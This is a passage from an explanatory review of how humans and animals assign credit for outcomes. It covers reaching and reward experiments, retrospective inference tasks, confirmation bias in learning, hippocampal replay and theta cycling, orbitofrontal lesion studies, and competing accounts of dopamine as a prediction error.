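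A third experiment tested ten people with a degenerative disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps correct movements. They preferred the safe target in all three versions of the game, while ten healthy people of similar age changed their preference as the earlier groups had. This suggests that the patients lacked the signal, but the evidence is weak because a test of whether the two groups responded differently across all three versions was not significant (p = 0.23). The groups did differ significantly in the version with the cursor.

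The patients may also have avoided risk for other reasons. People with this disease miss things every day, so they may expect to miss. *Beyond Motor Noise* (2019), a commentary, points out that cerebellar patients also learn unusually from rewards when the task needs only very simple movements, which suggests that the disease may also affect how they process rewards.

A related problem arises after a successful reach, because part of the movement was intended and part was accidental, and a person can deliberately repeat only the intended part. The review *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* (2022) describes work by Therrien and colleagues in which cerebellar patients behaved as if they attributed too much of the variation in their reaches to accident. They therefore learned less from each reward about which movement to choose next.

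### The same laboratory finds that belief matters after all

Four members of the 2016 team tested the automatic signal directly in *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency* (Parvin, McDougle and colleagues, 2018) and found no sign that it affected people's choices. Showing the cursor two seconds late almost eliminates the automatic correction of later reaches. If the same signal leads people to excuse a miss, a late cursor should make them blame the target again and avoid risk.

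The experiment had 60 participants in three groups. People who saw the cursor late took somewhat fewer risks than people who saw it at once. A third group, who saw the cursor at once but then waited an extra two seconds before the next turn, also took fewer risks, so the delay between turns could explain the change. All three groups still leaned towards the risky target. The data favoured no difference between the late-cursor and waiting groups by odds of about three to one, which is weak evidence.

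The next experiment, which gave clearer results, had eighty people reach for targets without seeing where their hand landed. The experimenters told half of them that a miss meant their aim was off, and the other half that targets paid out by chance however well they aimed. Within each half, some people also saw a cursor after every miss, always at the same spot midway between the two targets. These people knew the cursor meant nothing, but their reaches still drifted away from it, which shows that it produced a sensory prediction error.

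The instructions affected which target people chose, but the cursor did not. People who thought that misses came from the target preferred the safe target, while those who thought misses came from their own aim had no consistent preference.

This contradicts the 2016 finding that instructions make no difference. Parvin and colleagues suggest that in the earlier study the cursor always landed near the chosen target and moved with the hand, so people may have still felt in control whatever the experimenters told them. The earlier study also had only ten people per group, half as many as the later one. The later study gives better evidence about what matters because it varied belief and the movement signal separately.

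Belief in control may affect choices because the two targets were the same size and distance away. Someone who thinks her aim causes the misses should therefore expect to miss both equally often and choose the larger prize. Parvin and colleagues make a similar point with a model in which people who blamed their aim adjusted their estimate of the chance of a hit more slowly, as if recent misses were random and of little use in predicting the next reach.

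Seeing a near miss may increase risk-taking beyond the effect of believing that aim matters. People in the first experiment, who saw their cursor land close to the target, took more risks than people in the second, who had only been told that their aim mattered. So the traveller who wanders into the reeds is less likely to blame the river path if she believes that making the turning depended on her, and perhaps less likely still if she can see from the reeds where she went wrong.

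### Working out later which object earned the reward

In the mining game, players never found out for certain whether the thief had struck. People often do find out what happened, but only after the reward has arrived. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (2019), Moran, Keramati and colleagues designed a game to test whether people then go back and credit the right thing.

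Forty people learned which rooms of a castle each of four objects opened.

| Object | Rooms it opens |
|---|---|
| Key | Green and brown |
| Stove | Green and blue |
| Light bulb | Blue and a fourth room |
| Phone | Brown and the fourth room |

Each room held one treasure or nothing, and its chance of holding a treasure drifted slowly during the game. On two turns out of three, the player chose between two objects that opened a room in common, then saw what was in both rooms her chosen object opened.

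On every third turn, the participant chose between two pairs of objects. An invisible ghost then tossed a coin to pick one object from her pair, without revealing which. Suppose she chose the key and stove. The green room opened first, which gave no clue because both objects open it. If the brown room opened next, she could work out that the ghost had picked the key.

A player can learn in two ways. She can keep track of how good each room is and add up the values of the rooms an object opens, which is *model-based* learning because it needs a world model. Or she can credit the object itself with whatever she found, which is *model-free* learning because it doesn't need one. Moran and colleagues found signs of both on ordinary turns.

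The experimenters wanted to know whether the map guides model-free credit, so they needed choices that the value of the rooms could not affect. Suppose the ghost picked the key, and the next turn offers the key against the stove. A treasure in the green room raises the value of both objects equally for a player who adds up the rooms, so it should not change that player's choice. If the treasure does make the player more likely to choose the key, the player must have credited the key directly, and more than the stove.

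Three kinds of follow-up turn used this logic. The table shows them for a turn in which the player chose the key and the stove, and the ghost picked the key.

| Next choice | Treasure in question | What happened after a treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Key or phone | Brown room | Choice of the key rose by 16 percentage points |
| Stove or light bulb | Brown room | Choice of the stove rose by 9 percentage points |
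| Key or stove | Green room | Odds of choosing the key rose by about 22% |

Players gave the key, which had opened the brown room, more credit for that room than the stove, which had not. More remarkably, they also gave the key more credit for the green room, even though they did not know which object to credit when the treasure there appeared. They must have assigned or corrected that credit after the brown room opened.

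That last effect is small. It would raise an even chance of choosing the key to about 55%, and it was barely significant (p = 0.048). A model fitted to every choice in the game gives stronger evidence, with a higher learning rate for the object the ghost picked than for the one it rejected (p = 0.01). Moran and colleagues also tested players individually and could rule out equal learning rates for 12 of the 40, when about two would be expected by chance. The game was too short to show whether each player made the inference, so the average may combine players who usually made it with others who seldom did.

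Players also gave some credit to the stove, even though it doesn't open the brown room. An agent that made the inference and used it fully would have given the stove no credit. This pattern could have happened if players made no inference on some turns and split the credit evenly between the two objects on those turns. Players who relied more on the map in their ordinary choices also showed a larger difference in credit between the two objects, but the correlation was modest (0.29).

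The design cannot show when the correction happens. Players may have waited until both rooms were open before learning anything. Or they may have credited both objects immediately and then, between turns, replayed the episode with the key in the ghost's hand, much as in Dyna. Moran and colleagues consider both possibilities and leave the question open.

Players also had an unusually easy task. They knew the map perfectly before they started, and six other people never began because they could not learn it within an hour. Players always got the answer within the same turn, and it was always certain. The traveller may hear a week later that the river was probably high that morning, and nobody has shown with this game that she would then correct her estimate. But players did not need to identify the ghost's object, because they had seen both rooms and could work out the value of every object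 from those. They did it anyway, so people may do it more when it helps them.

Two later papers look at what people credit when an inference takes effort. *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment* (Moran, Dayan and Dolan, 2021) gives the example of authors who guess the identity of an anonymous reviewer, blame that person for a bad review without having observed them, and ask for someone else next time. In a second 2021 paper, Moran, Dayan and Dolan found that model-based learning was stronger for outcomes that affected the difference in value between the options on offer. In a choice between key and stove, those would be the brown and blue rooms, since the green room doesn't affect the difference.

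### News about a later step

Suppose the traveller learned in spring that the river path leads to an inn and the hill path to a farm, and that the inn serves better food. In summer a friend drives her to the farm, where a new cook now makes better food than the inn. The next time she reaches the fork, she should take the hill path. But she wasn't at the fork that summer, so a simple temporal-difference learner in her place would still have the old value for the hill path and would take the river path.

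Psychologists call a change of choice in this situation *retrospective revaluation*. The traveller can use a world model to make this change in two ways. She can simulate both paths when she reaches the fork, or replay the hill walk in her head beforehand, so that its value has already changed by the time she gets there.

*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto, 2014) reports four experiments on whether people simulate only when choosing or also use simulation beforehand to train their habits. People learned a two-step task, then new payoffs for the second step alone, and then faced the first step again. A distracting second task made them less likely to change their first choice, but a short rest before the test reduced this effect. Someone who simulates only when choosing should gain little from an earlier rest. Gershman,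 Markman and Otto concluded that people use a world model to replay and simulate experience, which trains their habits, as in Dyna.

We cannot tell from people's choices whether they replayed anything, because distraction may instead weaken their memory of the new payoffs, and rest may help them recover from a tiring task.

*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) used a similar game in which 24 people played a thief who moved between buildings in search of money. The new payoffs made a different first move better in some blocks but not in others. Comparing the two kinds of block within each player makes it harder to mistake forgetting or boredom for revaluation. The study looked for replay in recordings of brain activity.

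Asking people how much they like something can reveal changes in value that don't show in their choices. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) used a common two-stage task in which a first choice leads to one of two second choices and then to a reward. A person who simulates ahead when choosing and a person who revises old values after each reward make the same decisions in this task, so the study also had people rate the shapes they chose between. The ratings, but not the choices, suggested that people used their knowledge of how the stages connect to revise the value of the first-stage shapes after each reward, as though working out what they should have done.

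That supports the idea that people revise earlier values after the event. But if the revised values appear in ratings and don't visibly affect choices, they may matter little for behaviour in that task. Asking people for a rating might also prompt a calculation they would not otherwise make.

### Seeing what the other option would have paid

In theory, an agent with full-information feedback, which shows the outcomes of every option, loses little by taking only one action at a time. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) examined how people use such feedback. In one experiment, 20 people saw only the outcome of the option they had chosen. In another, 20 people also saw the outcome of the other option.

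People learned more from good news than from bad news about the option they had chosen, but more from bad news about the option they had not chosen. Both biases favour the choice the person has just made, so Palminteri and colleagues call them both confirmation bias.

Suppose a player sees the outcomes of two options on every turn, and her learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that support her choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it. Each option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If she keeps choosing the same one, her estimate of its value settles around 0.75 and her estimate for the other around 0.25, although both are worth 0.5. If the other option then improves and pays 1 on 80% of turns, her estimate for it rises only to about 0.57, so she still prefers the worse option.

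This learner has full information about the outcomes but discounts the part that would correct her. She can get stuck in the same way as the agent with the spurious proof, although that agent never sees the 10-dollar bill pay out.

A bias of this kind is hard to distinguish from a habit of repeating choices, because both make people stick with their current option. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) reanalysed the same data. A model without habits reproduced the original finding that people learn more from good news about their choice (p = 0.03). When the model included a habit that builds up gradually with repetition, the difference disappeared (p = 0.88). In both experiments, the best-fitting model was one in which people simply become more likely to repeat past choices.

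Some of the apparent bias in how people assign credit may therefore come from habit. The reanalysis does not rule out the bias, because experiments with 20 people each could miss a moderate effect. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need situations in which habit and biased learning lead to different behavior, such as a first choice between options that the person has never chosen but whose outcomes they have seen.

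*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) notes that research over the past decade suggests confirmation bias can help individuals make decisions. With the same learning rates, if the options pay out 60% and 40% of the time and the player already chooses the better one, her estimates settle around 0.82 and 0.18. This exaggerated gap makes her less likely to switch after a run of bad luck, which helps her while the payout rates are stable but hurts her if the other option becomes better.

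Expectations can also change the outcome that a person experiences. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) considers people who see an uninformative cue suggesting that a stimulus will be painful or a task hard. If the cue changes their experience but they learn equally from experiences that agree and disagree with it, their expectations should still return to the true average, but more slowly. If they also learn more from experiences that agree with the cue, the false belief can persist or even grow. Their prediction errors are then unreliable, because the belief they are testing has altered the outcomes they experience.

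### How many strategies a person can judge at once

People choose between whole strategies as well as single options. A strategy here is a set of links between situations, actions and expected outcomes, such as the traveller's routine for wet weather. She follows one strategy at a time, but the outcome may also be evidence about the others. If she followed her dry-weather routine and got soaked, the wet-weather routine gains credit even though she didn't use it.

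Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, used computer models and behavioural experiments to estimate how many strategies a person can track at once. Participants learned by trial and error which response went with which stimulus, and the correct rules changed without warning. The models that best matched their behaviour tracked only three or four strategies at a time.

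In a later study, *Foundations of Human Reasoning in the Prefrontal Cortex* (2014), Maël Donoso, Collins and Koechlin concluded that people judge the reliability of the strategy in control and of two or three alternatives, which gives the same total. In *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* (2014), Koechlin suggests that rodents can judge only the strategy they are using and that the ability to judge unused ones evolved recently in humans. The behavioural experiments on people cannot test this theory's claims about rodents.

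Unlike MOSAIC, Collins and Koechlin's learner can detect that all of its models are wrong. It checks whether each strategy it monitors is more likely than not to fit the present situation. If none is, it starts to build a new one. A traveller who judged her models this way could notice that neither "dry path" nor "flooded path" explains an hour in the reeds.

The figure of three or four comes from fitting models to choices, and a different family of models might give a different number. It counts strategies, and it suggests that a person can use an outcome to judge only a few of the ways she might have decided. Because one strategy can contain many imagined futures, the figure does not measure how many futures she can imagine before she acts.

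## Brain recordings and interventions

In the castle game, players credited the right object once the second room had opened, but their choices could not show whether they had waited for the answer or corrected themselves later by replaying the episode. Recordings of brain activity can help because they show what a brain represents between an outcome and the next choice. But a recording only shows that activity accompanies a choice. To find out whether the activity causes learning, experimenters have to remove it, by destroying tissue or silencing cells, or produce it by stimulation. Most evidence about imagined alternatives comes from recordings, but lesions and stimulation provide some of the best evidence about which action gets the credit.

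### Does the brain prepare two reaches at once?

The dorsal premotor cortex helps prepare arm movements. Many of its cells have a preferred direction and fire most when the animal is about to reach that way. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, recorded such cells in monkeys that saw two possible targets and had to wait for a cue to learn which one to reach for. During the wait, 43% of the directional cells involved in the task fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together, the cells signalled both reaches at the same time. According to *Should I stay or should I go?*, a review of goal-directed action, the signal for the correct reach grew stronger after the cue and the other one faded.

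If this is right, the brain prepares several competing actions in parallel. But these early studies used single electrodes and averaged each cell's activity over many trials, which can hide what happened on any one trial.

Suppose a cell that prefers rightward reaches fires 30 times a second when the monkey plans to reach right, 10 times when it plans to reach left, and 15 times when it plans to reach up or down. A second cell has the same pattern with left and right exchanged. If the monkey half-prepares both reaches on every trial, each cell might fire 20 times a second. If the monkey instead picks one reach at random on each trial, each cell fires 30 times a second on half the trials and 10 times on the other half, which also averages 20.

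Cisek and Kalaska tested for random guessing by measuring how often a cell fired above its threshold of 15. They pooled trials in which the correct target later turned out to lie in the cell's preferred direction with trials in which it lay in the opposite direction. A cell that takes part in both plans fires at 20 and exceeds the threshold on every trial. Under random guessing, the cell fires at either 30 or 10, so it exceeds the threshold on half the trials.

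Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found a case in which the test fails. Suppose the monkey plans a rightward reach on nearly every trial and switches if the cue tells it to go left. The right-preferring cell then fires at 30 during almost every wait, whichever target turns out to be correct, so it passes the test nearly every time although the monkey never plans two reaches at once. The left-preferring cell fires at 10, which should show that the monkey has only one plan, but the analysis probably discards this cell. The analysis keeps only cells that respond most to pairs of targets lying along their preferred direction, and this cell responds more to the up-and-down pair. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey with strong preferences and single plans, the test wrongly indicated double plans (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

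They avoided averaging by recording more than a hundred cells at once in each of two monkeys, which was enough to read the plan on a single trial. On trials with only one target, their method identified the coming reach 97% and 98% of the time. They then scored each moment of the wait from 0 to 1 for how closely the activity resembled two plans together.

| Share of activity scoring above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
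|---|---|---|
| One target shown | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets shown | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated double plans | 84% | 87% |

The activity looked almost exactly the same with two targets on the screen as with one. The monkeys also strongly preferred one target of each pair, planning for it about 75% of the time on average, so averaging could produce the error seen in the simulation. When Dekleva and colleagues averaged their data in the old way, they also got an apparent double plan.

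On trials without a cue, the monkey's first plan predicted which target it would choose. On trials with a cue, the monkeys reached for the wrong target 16% and 27% of the time, and in over 90% of these errors the monkey reached for the target it had first planned to choose. In some of these errors, the monkey switched to the correct plan when it saw the cue and then switched back. A learner that knew only that it got no reward might blame its reading of the cue, when the error came from an earlier plan it had not fully abandoned.

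Dekleva and colleagues' result removes much of the support for parallel planning, but they leave open the possibility that premotor cortex can hold two plans at once. Their monkeys had little to memorise and plenty of time, so a simple strategy was enough, and longer training might produce double plans.

### Futures that take turns

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. A place cell can also fire when the animal is somewhere else. If the cells for the left arm of a maze fire while a rat is still approaching the fork, its brain is representing a place it might go.

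In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded place cells in rats that ran through a forked maze and had to choose the correct arm without any external signal. As a rat approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm sometimes fired in strict alternation. The alternation followed the theta rhythm, a wave of activity that repeats about eight times a second while a rat moves, so the cells for each arm fired during one cycle of about 125 milliseconds, then the cells for the other arm fired during the next.

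A run of alternation can easily happen by chance, since a fair coin tossed four times alternates perfectly one time in eight. Kay and colleagues counted runs of at least four cycles and compared them with the runs in 10,000 random shuffles of the cycle order. The real data contained more alternation than expected by chance (P = 0.0034), and 93 of the 141 runs were individually significant.

The first half of each cycle mostly represented where the rat was, and the second half represented a place it might go. In the preprint of the same paper, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) compare the arrangement to time-division multiplexing, in which several telephone calls share one line by taking very short turns.

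At this speed, alternation would look simultaneous in any recording that blurred a few tenths of a second together. Dekleva and colleagues smoothed their premotor data over a few hundred milliseconds, so their score would have counted two reach plans that alternated eight times a second as a double plan. They saw almost no double plans, which suggests that the premotor cortex was not switching quickly between the two reaches either. It seems to have planned one reach and, at most, later switched to the other.

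The recordings don't show whether or how the rats used the alternation. It was stronger before the choice than after, which fits a role in deciding, but the arm that the cells represented did not reliably predict which arm the rat took. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review that discusses the finding, suggests that such activity may represent unreal possibilities in general, not only the future the animal expects. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, predict which circuit keeps the alternatives apart in time. Disrupting that circuit while leaving the rest of the rhythm intact would show whether a rat chooses worse without the alternation.

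The animals in both studies had only two options. The results favour serial over parallel representation in those tasks, but they don't provide an estimate of how many branches a brain could work through before it acts.

### Replaying the path backwards

In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson recorded place cells in rats that ran along a track and stopped at the end for food. While a rat paused, the cells that had fired during the run fired again in reverse order, from the food back towards the start, replaying several seconds of running in a fraction of a second. This happened even after the first run on a new track. Foster and Wilson suggested that this reverse replay could solve the temporal credit assignment problem. If food causes a burst of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and the burst then fades, the places nearest the food would be replayed while the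 dopamine signal was strongest and so gain the most value.

Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, found that human replay runs faster than the original experience and reverses direction after a reward, as it does in rodents. After participants had learned a rule for ordering objects, they saw new objects in a scrambled order, and their brains replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied.

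An animal has far more memories than it has time to replay, so it matters which ones come first. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule in 2018, starting from agents such as Dyna that learn from simulated steps. Each replay updates the value of one action in one state, and its priority is

priority = gain × need

gain = Σₐ [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] × Q_new(s, a)

need = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(the agent is in state s after i steps)

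Here π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the update, and Q_new contains the updated action values. *Exploring replay* justifies the first factor on the grounds that an update is useful only if it changes what the agent would do.

The traveller values the river at 6.8 and the hill at 5. Suppose she remembers that the hill path now ends at a better inn. If the memory raises the hill's value to 9, she will switch paths and the gain is 9 − 6.8 = 2.2. If it raises the hill's value only to 6, she will still take the river and the gain is zero.

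Need measures how soon and how often she will be at the fork again. If she gets there every day from tomorrow and discounts each day by a factor of 0.9, the need is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the priority is about 20. Another fork that she reaches only every tenth day has a need of about 0.54. Even with a gain of 20, a memory about that fork would have a priority of only about 11, so she should think about the daily fork first.

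The rule explains the direction of replay. Just after an unexpected reward, backward replay is best, as in Dyna-Q's four-cell corridor, because at each moment only updating the next step back yields any gain. When an agent is about to set off, need is highest for the places just ahead, which favours forward replay.

The rule does not explain how a brain would find the best memory to replay. To calculate the gain exactly, the agent would have to do the update first and see how its choice changed. The rule is a standard for judging replay, and a brain might approximate it with a signal that is easier to compute, such as surprise.

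### Crediting a path that nobody just took

Liu, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *Experience replay is associated with efficient nonlocal learning*, tested these ideas in people. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, and a task that separated learning about a path just taken from learning about other paths.

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes a task in which participants learn six sequences of items, each beginning at one of three starting points and finishing at one of two endings. They then find out that, from one starting point, only one of the two endings is rewarded. A person who understands the structure should now prefer that ending from the other two starting points as well. A simple temporal-difference learner would change only the values on the path it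 took.

Liu and colleagues found that after people received a reward, their brains replayed paths they had not just taken, in backward order and with about 160 milliseconds between items. This replay was associated with more efficient learning of action values. Both the replay and the learning were stronger for experiences that would be of more benefit later, as gain and need predict.

This is the closest match so far between a brain recording and the form of credit assignment that a planner needs, but it is only a correlation. People who understood the task better might have both replayed more and learned more. *A unifying account of replay* also offers a different explanation. In its model, replay follows associations between memories and the contexts in which they were formed, and rewards strengthen the memory. When the model replayed the six sequences during a simulated rest, it came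 to favour unvisited paths to the rewarded ending, even though it never calculates which replay would most improve a decision.

Need is also hard to separate from memory strength. The places an animal will visit often are usually places it has visited often before, and frequent experiences leave stronger memories. To find out which one controls replay, an experiment would have to make a rarely visited place suddenly important.

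### Is replay a plan for the next choice?

A rat that replays a path before choosing is not necessarily considering that path. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested this in a maze with eight arms, where the location of the reward changed and the rats had to remember it. Replay before a choice did not reliably match the arm the rat then chose. It more often represented places where the rat had found reward earlier and places it had not visited recently. They concluded that replay helps to store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

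*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports a similar pattern in rats that learned to avoid electric shocks. Nearly all the replay happened at the main reward site after a trial, and very little at the point of choice. In one rat, the two replays just before a choice both ran up an arm with a shock, and the rat then took the safe arm. The rat may have considered the shock and rejected it, but two events in one rat are too few to establish this.

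Other evidence favours planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reanalysed recordings from rats in a navigation task and found that forward replays related to later behaviour much as simulated plans did in an artificial network. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no choice was imminent, they instead replayed paths they had visited less often recently. Replay may therefore serve different functions at different times, so a study that examines only one period would miss some of them.

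The rat result from the eight-armed maze is stronger evidence against the idea that each replay previews the next move than against a role for replay in credit assignment. An agent that revises the value of a distant arm may not use the new value until several choices later, so its replay need not predict what it does next. But the gain-and-need rule doesn't easily explain why replay favors places the rat hasn't visited recently, unless the rat expects to return to them soon. A memory system that refreshes memories it might otherwise lose would explain that preference more simply.

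Recordings alone are unlikely to show whether replay assigns credit, and interventions on replay are still imprecise. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, found that rats learning a new route replayed places linked to reward and an improved path they had never used. They also report that the rats needed the hippocampal activity that occurred during learning to settle into the new behaviour. This shows that the activity matters, but blocking it removes all the information it carries, not only information about credit. To show that replay assigns credit, an experimenter would have to suppress replays of one path but not another, then check whether only the first path kept its old value.

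### Losing track of which choice paid

Clearer interventions have tested which choice gets the credit. *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (Walton, Behrens and colleagues, 2010) studied monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. The monkeys chose repeatedly among three pictures whose chances of reward changed over time.

Monkeys with lesions in this region had trouble finding the new best picture after a change, but they switched between pictures more than before. Walton and colleagues concluded that the monkeys still responded to reward but no longer linked each reward to the choice that produced it, and relied instead on a rough average of their recent choices and rewards. Many researchers had thought that this region lets an animal abandon a choice that is no longer rewarded, which would predict that monkeys with lesions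 keep choosing the old favourite.

Suppose a monkey chooses picture A five times, then tries B and gets a reward. If the monkey assigns credit precisely, B gets all of it. If it instead spreads credit over recent choices, with each choice getting 0.7 times as much as the one after it, B gets a weight of 1 and the five choices of A get a combined weight of 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 + 0.17 = 1.94. The reward for choosing B then makes the monkey more inclined to go back to A. Walton and colleagues saw this kind of error after the lesions.

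The example also shows why the damage is hard to see when nothing is changing. If the monkey has chosen A six times in a row, both learners give all the credit to A. Spreading credit over neighbouring choices does harm only when those choices differ, as they do when an animal searches for a new best option.

In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues damaged monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex with a toxin that kills cells but spares the nerve fibres passing through, and found that the monkeys could still adapt when the best choice changed. Some effects of older lesions may therefore have come from damage to such fibres. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, a review, places credit assignment further to the side, in area 47/12o. Damaging that area, or disrupting it with focused ultrasound, leaves monkeys inclined to repeat any choice they made while rewards in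 general were plentiful, even if that choice did not earn them.

Imaging studies point to the same region, though they measure only correlations. Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment*, scanned monkeys and found activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex that predicted whether they would stay with a choice after a win and leave it after a loss. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* found that healthy people use precise credit assignment and a cruder kind of learning based on timing at once. Precise credit dominated their behaviour and correlated with activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, while the cruder learning involved other regions. The lesions may therefore remove the precise system and expose a cruder one that was already running, rather than create a faulty way of learning.

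### Dopamine first credits too much, then less

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed in the 1990s that dopamine cells in monkeys respond to an unexpected reward, stop responding to the reward once a cue predicts it, and fire below their normal rate when a predicted reward does not come. This pattern closely matches the temporal-difference error, and most researchers came to think that dopamine carries that error to the rest of the brain.

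In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether such a signal causes learning. Rats that already know one cue predicts sugar normally learn little about a second cue that appears with the first, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. When the researchers stimulated dopamine cells just as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, so an artificial surprise signal was enough to assign credit to it.

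A dopamine signal that reaches many cells at once does not identify the action that caused it. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) studied how mice learn which action it was. Sensors tracked the mice as they moved freely, and whenever a mouse happened to make one particular movement, a light stimulated its dopamine cells. The experimenters therefore knew exactly which action deserved the credit, which they seldom know when an animal learns from food.

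The first few stimulations changed much of the mice's behavior. They made the target movement more often, but also similar movements and movements they had made in the few seconds before the stimulation. With more repetitions, the extra movements declined and the target movement remained. When the mice had to make two movements in order, and the two were usually far apart in time, they refined the second movement, which was closer to the stimulation, before the first.

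An eligibility trace would produce the early stage, because it credits whatever the animal did recently. It can also produce the later stage if an action loses credit whenever no dopamine follows. Suppose a mouse often raises its head shortly before the target movement, but only one head-raise in five leads to it. The first stimulation credits both actions. After many repetitions, dopamine has followed every target movement but only a fifth of the head-raises, so the target movement has more credit. When movements resemble each other, the mouse also has to find out which feature of the movement matters, which is a structural problem in addition to the temporal one.

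Stimulation shows that dopamine can produce this sequence of broad and then narrow credit. Natural rewards may work differently, because they cause weaker and more varied signals and come with tastes and sights that help to identify what caused the reward. The early stage resembles the spread of credit in Walton and colleagues' monkeys, though nobody has shown that an orbitofrontal lesion prevents the narrowing in mice.

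Dopamine may also be less uniform than a single broadcast error. In 2021 Arif Hamid, Michael Frank and Christopher Moore recorded waves of dopamine that swept across the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The waves travelled from the middle outwards when a mouse's behaviour controlled the reward, and in the opposite direction when it did not. The researchers proposed that the direction steers credit towards the part of the striatum best suited to the situation, much as responsibilities steer learning towards one module in MOSAIC. This would let the brain assign credit using beliefs about control, which affected whom or what people blamed in the reaching experiments. The evidence comes from recordings, which do not show that reversing a wave would redirect the credit.

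### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the whole account of dopamine as a prediction error. They argue that predicting what follows every cue takes a lot of work because the world is full of sights and sounds. Rewards are rarer, so an animal could instead wait for a reward and then search its memory for what came before it.

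In one theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. To find the causes of a reward, the animal measures how often a cue preceded the reward and compares this with how often it would have done so by chance. This comparison resembles the contribution coefficients used in hindsight methods, which also measure whether an action came before an outcome more often than usual. The animal can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a reward is after the cue. If a whistle came before 80 of 100 rewards and sounded 160 times in all, the chance of a reward after a whistle is 0.8 × 100/160 = 0.5.

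In most experiments the two theories predict nearly the same dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine in mice in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. The table gives five of the tests.

| Test | Prediction-error theory | Looking-back theory | Result |
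|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| Sugar comes after a longer wait than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Delay between cue and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar no longer follows the cue | Response to cue vanishes as the mouse stops licking | Response remains | Remained well after licking stopped |
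| The cue sounds again before the first cue's sugar arrives | Response falls below normal | Smaller rise | Smaller rise |

Ten of the eleven tests were recordings. In the other, mice learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, while the experimenters used light to suppress dopamine cells from the second cue until the sugar arrived. If credot had to pass back through the second cue one step at a time, as in a simple temporal-difference learner, the suppression should have prevented learning about the first cue. Every mouse learned anyway, and dopamine developed a positive response to the first cue. The argument depends on the strength of the suppression, since weak suppression might leave some error to learn from. Jeong and colleagues measured a drop of about 0.6 times the response to sugar and calculated that the standard theory predicts no learning with a drop that large.

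They also looked for a dopamine response that starts near the reward and moves gradually back to the cue during training, as step-by-step credit assignment would produce. They did not find one, although Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier in 2022.

### The reply from prediction-error theorists

The dispute is about what a mouse thinks is happening between trials. A temporal-difference model needs a list of states, and an experimenter has to guess which states the animal distinguishes. Many earlier models represented only the trial, defined as the time from cue to reward. These models predict that free sugar between trials will not affect the response to the cue, but Jeong and colleagues saw the response decline.

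*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) examined that case more closely, also in mice. Some mice received extra rewards without warning, while others received extra rewards that a different cue announced. A simplified version, in which reward follows all 50 presentations of the original cue, shows why the comparison is useful.

| | No extra rewards | 50 extra, no warning | 50 extra, with their own cue |
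|---|---|---|---|
| Original cues followed by a reward | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Rewards that followed the original cue | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Licking and dopamine after the original cue | High | Lower | High |

The proportion of cues followed by a reward is the same in every column. The proportion of rewards preceded by the cue falls equally with either kind of extra reward. The mice reacted to only one kind, so neither proportion alone can explain their behaviour. The study reports that its results conflict with the theory of Jeong and colleagues.

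A temporal-difference model can explain these results if it also assigns a value to the time between trials. When extra rewards come without warning, one could arrive at any moment, so waiting already has value and the original cue adds less. When another cue announces the extra rewards, the absence of that cue means none is about to come, so the original cue adds nearly as much value as before.

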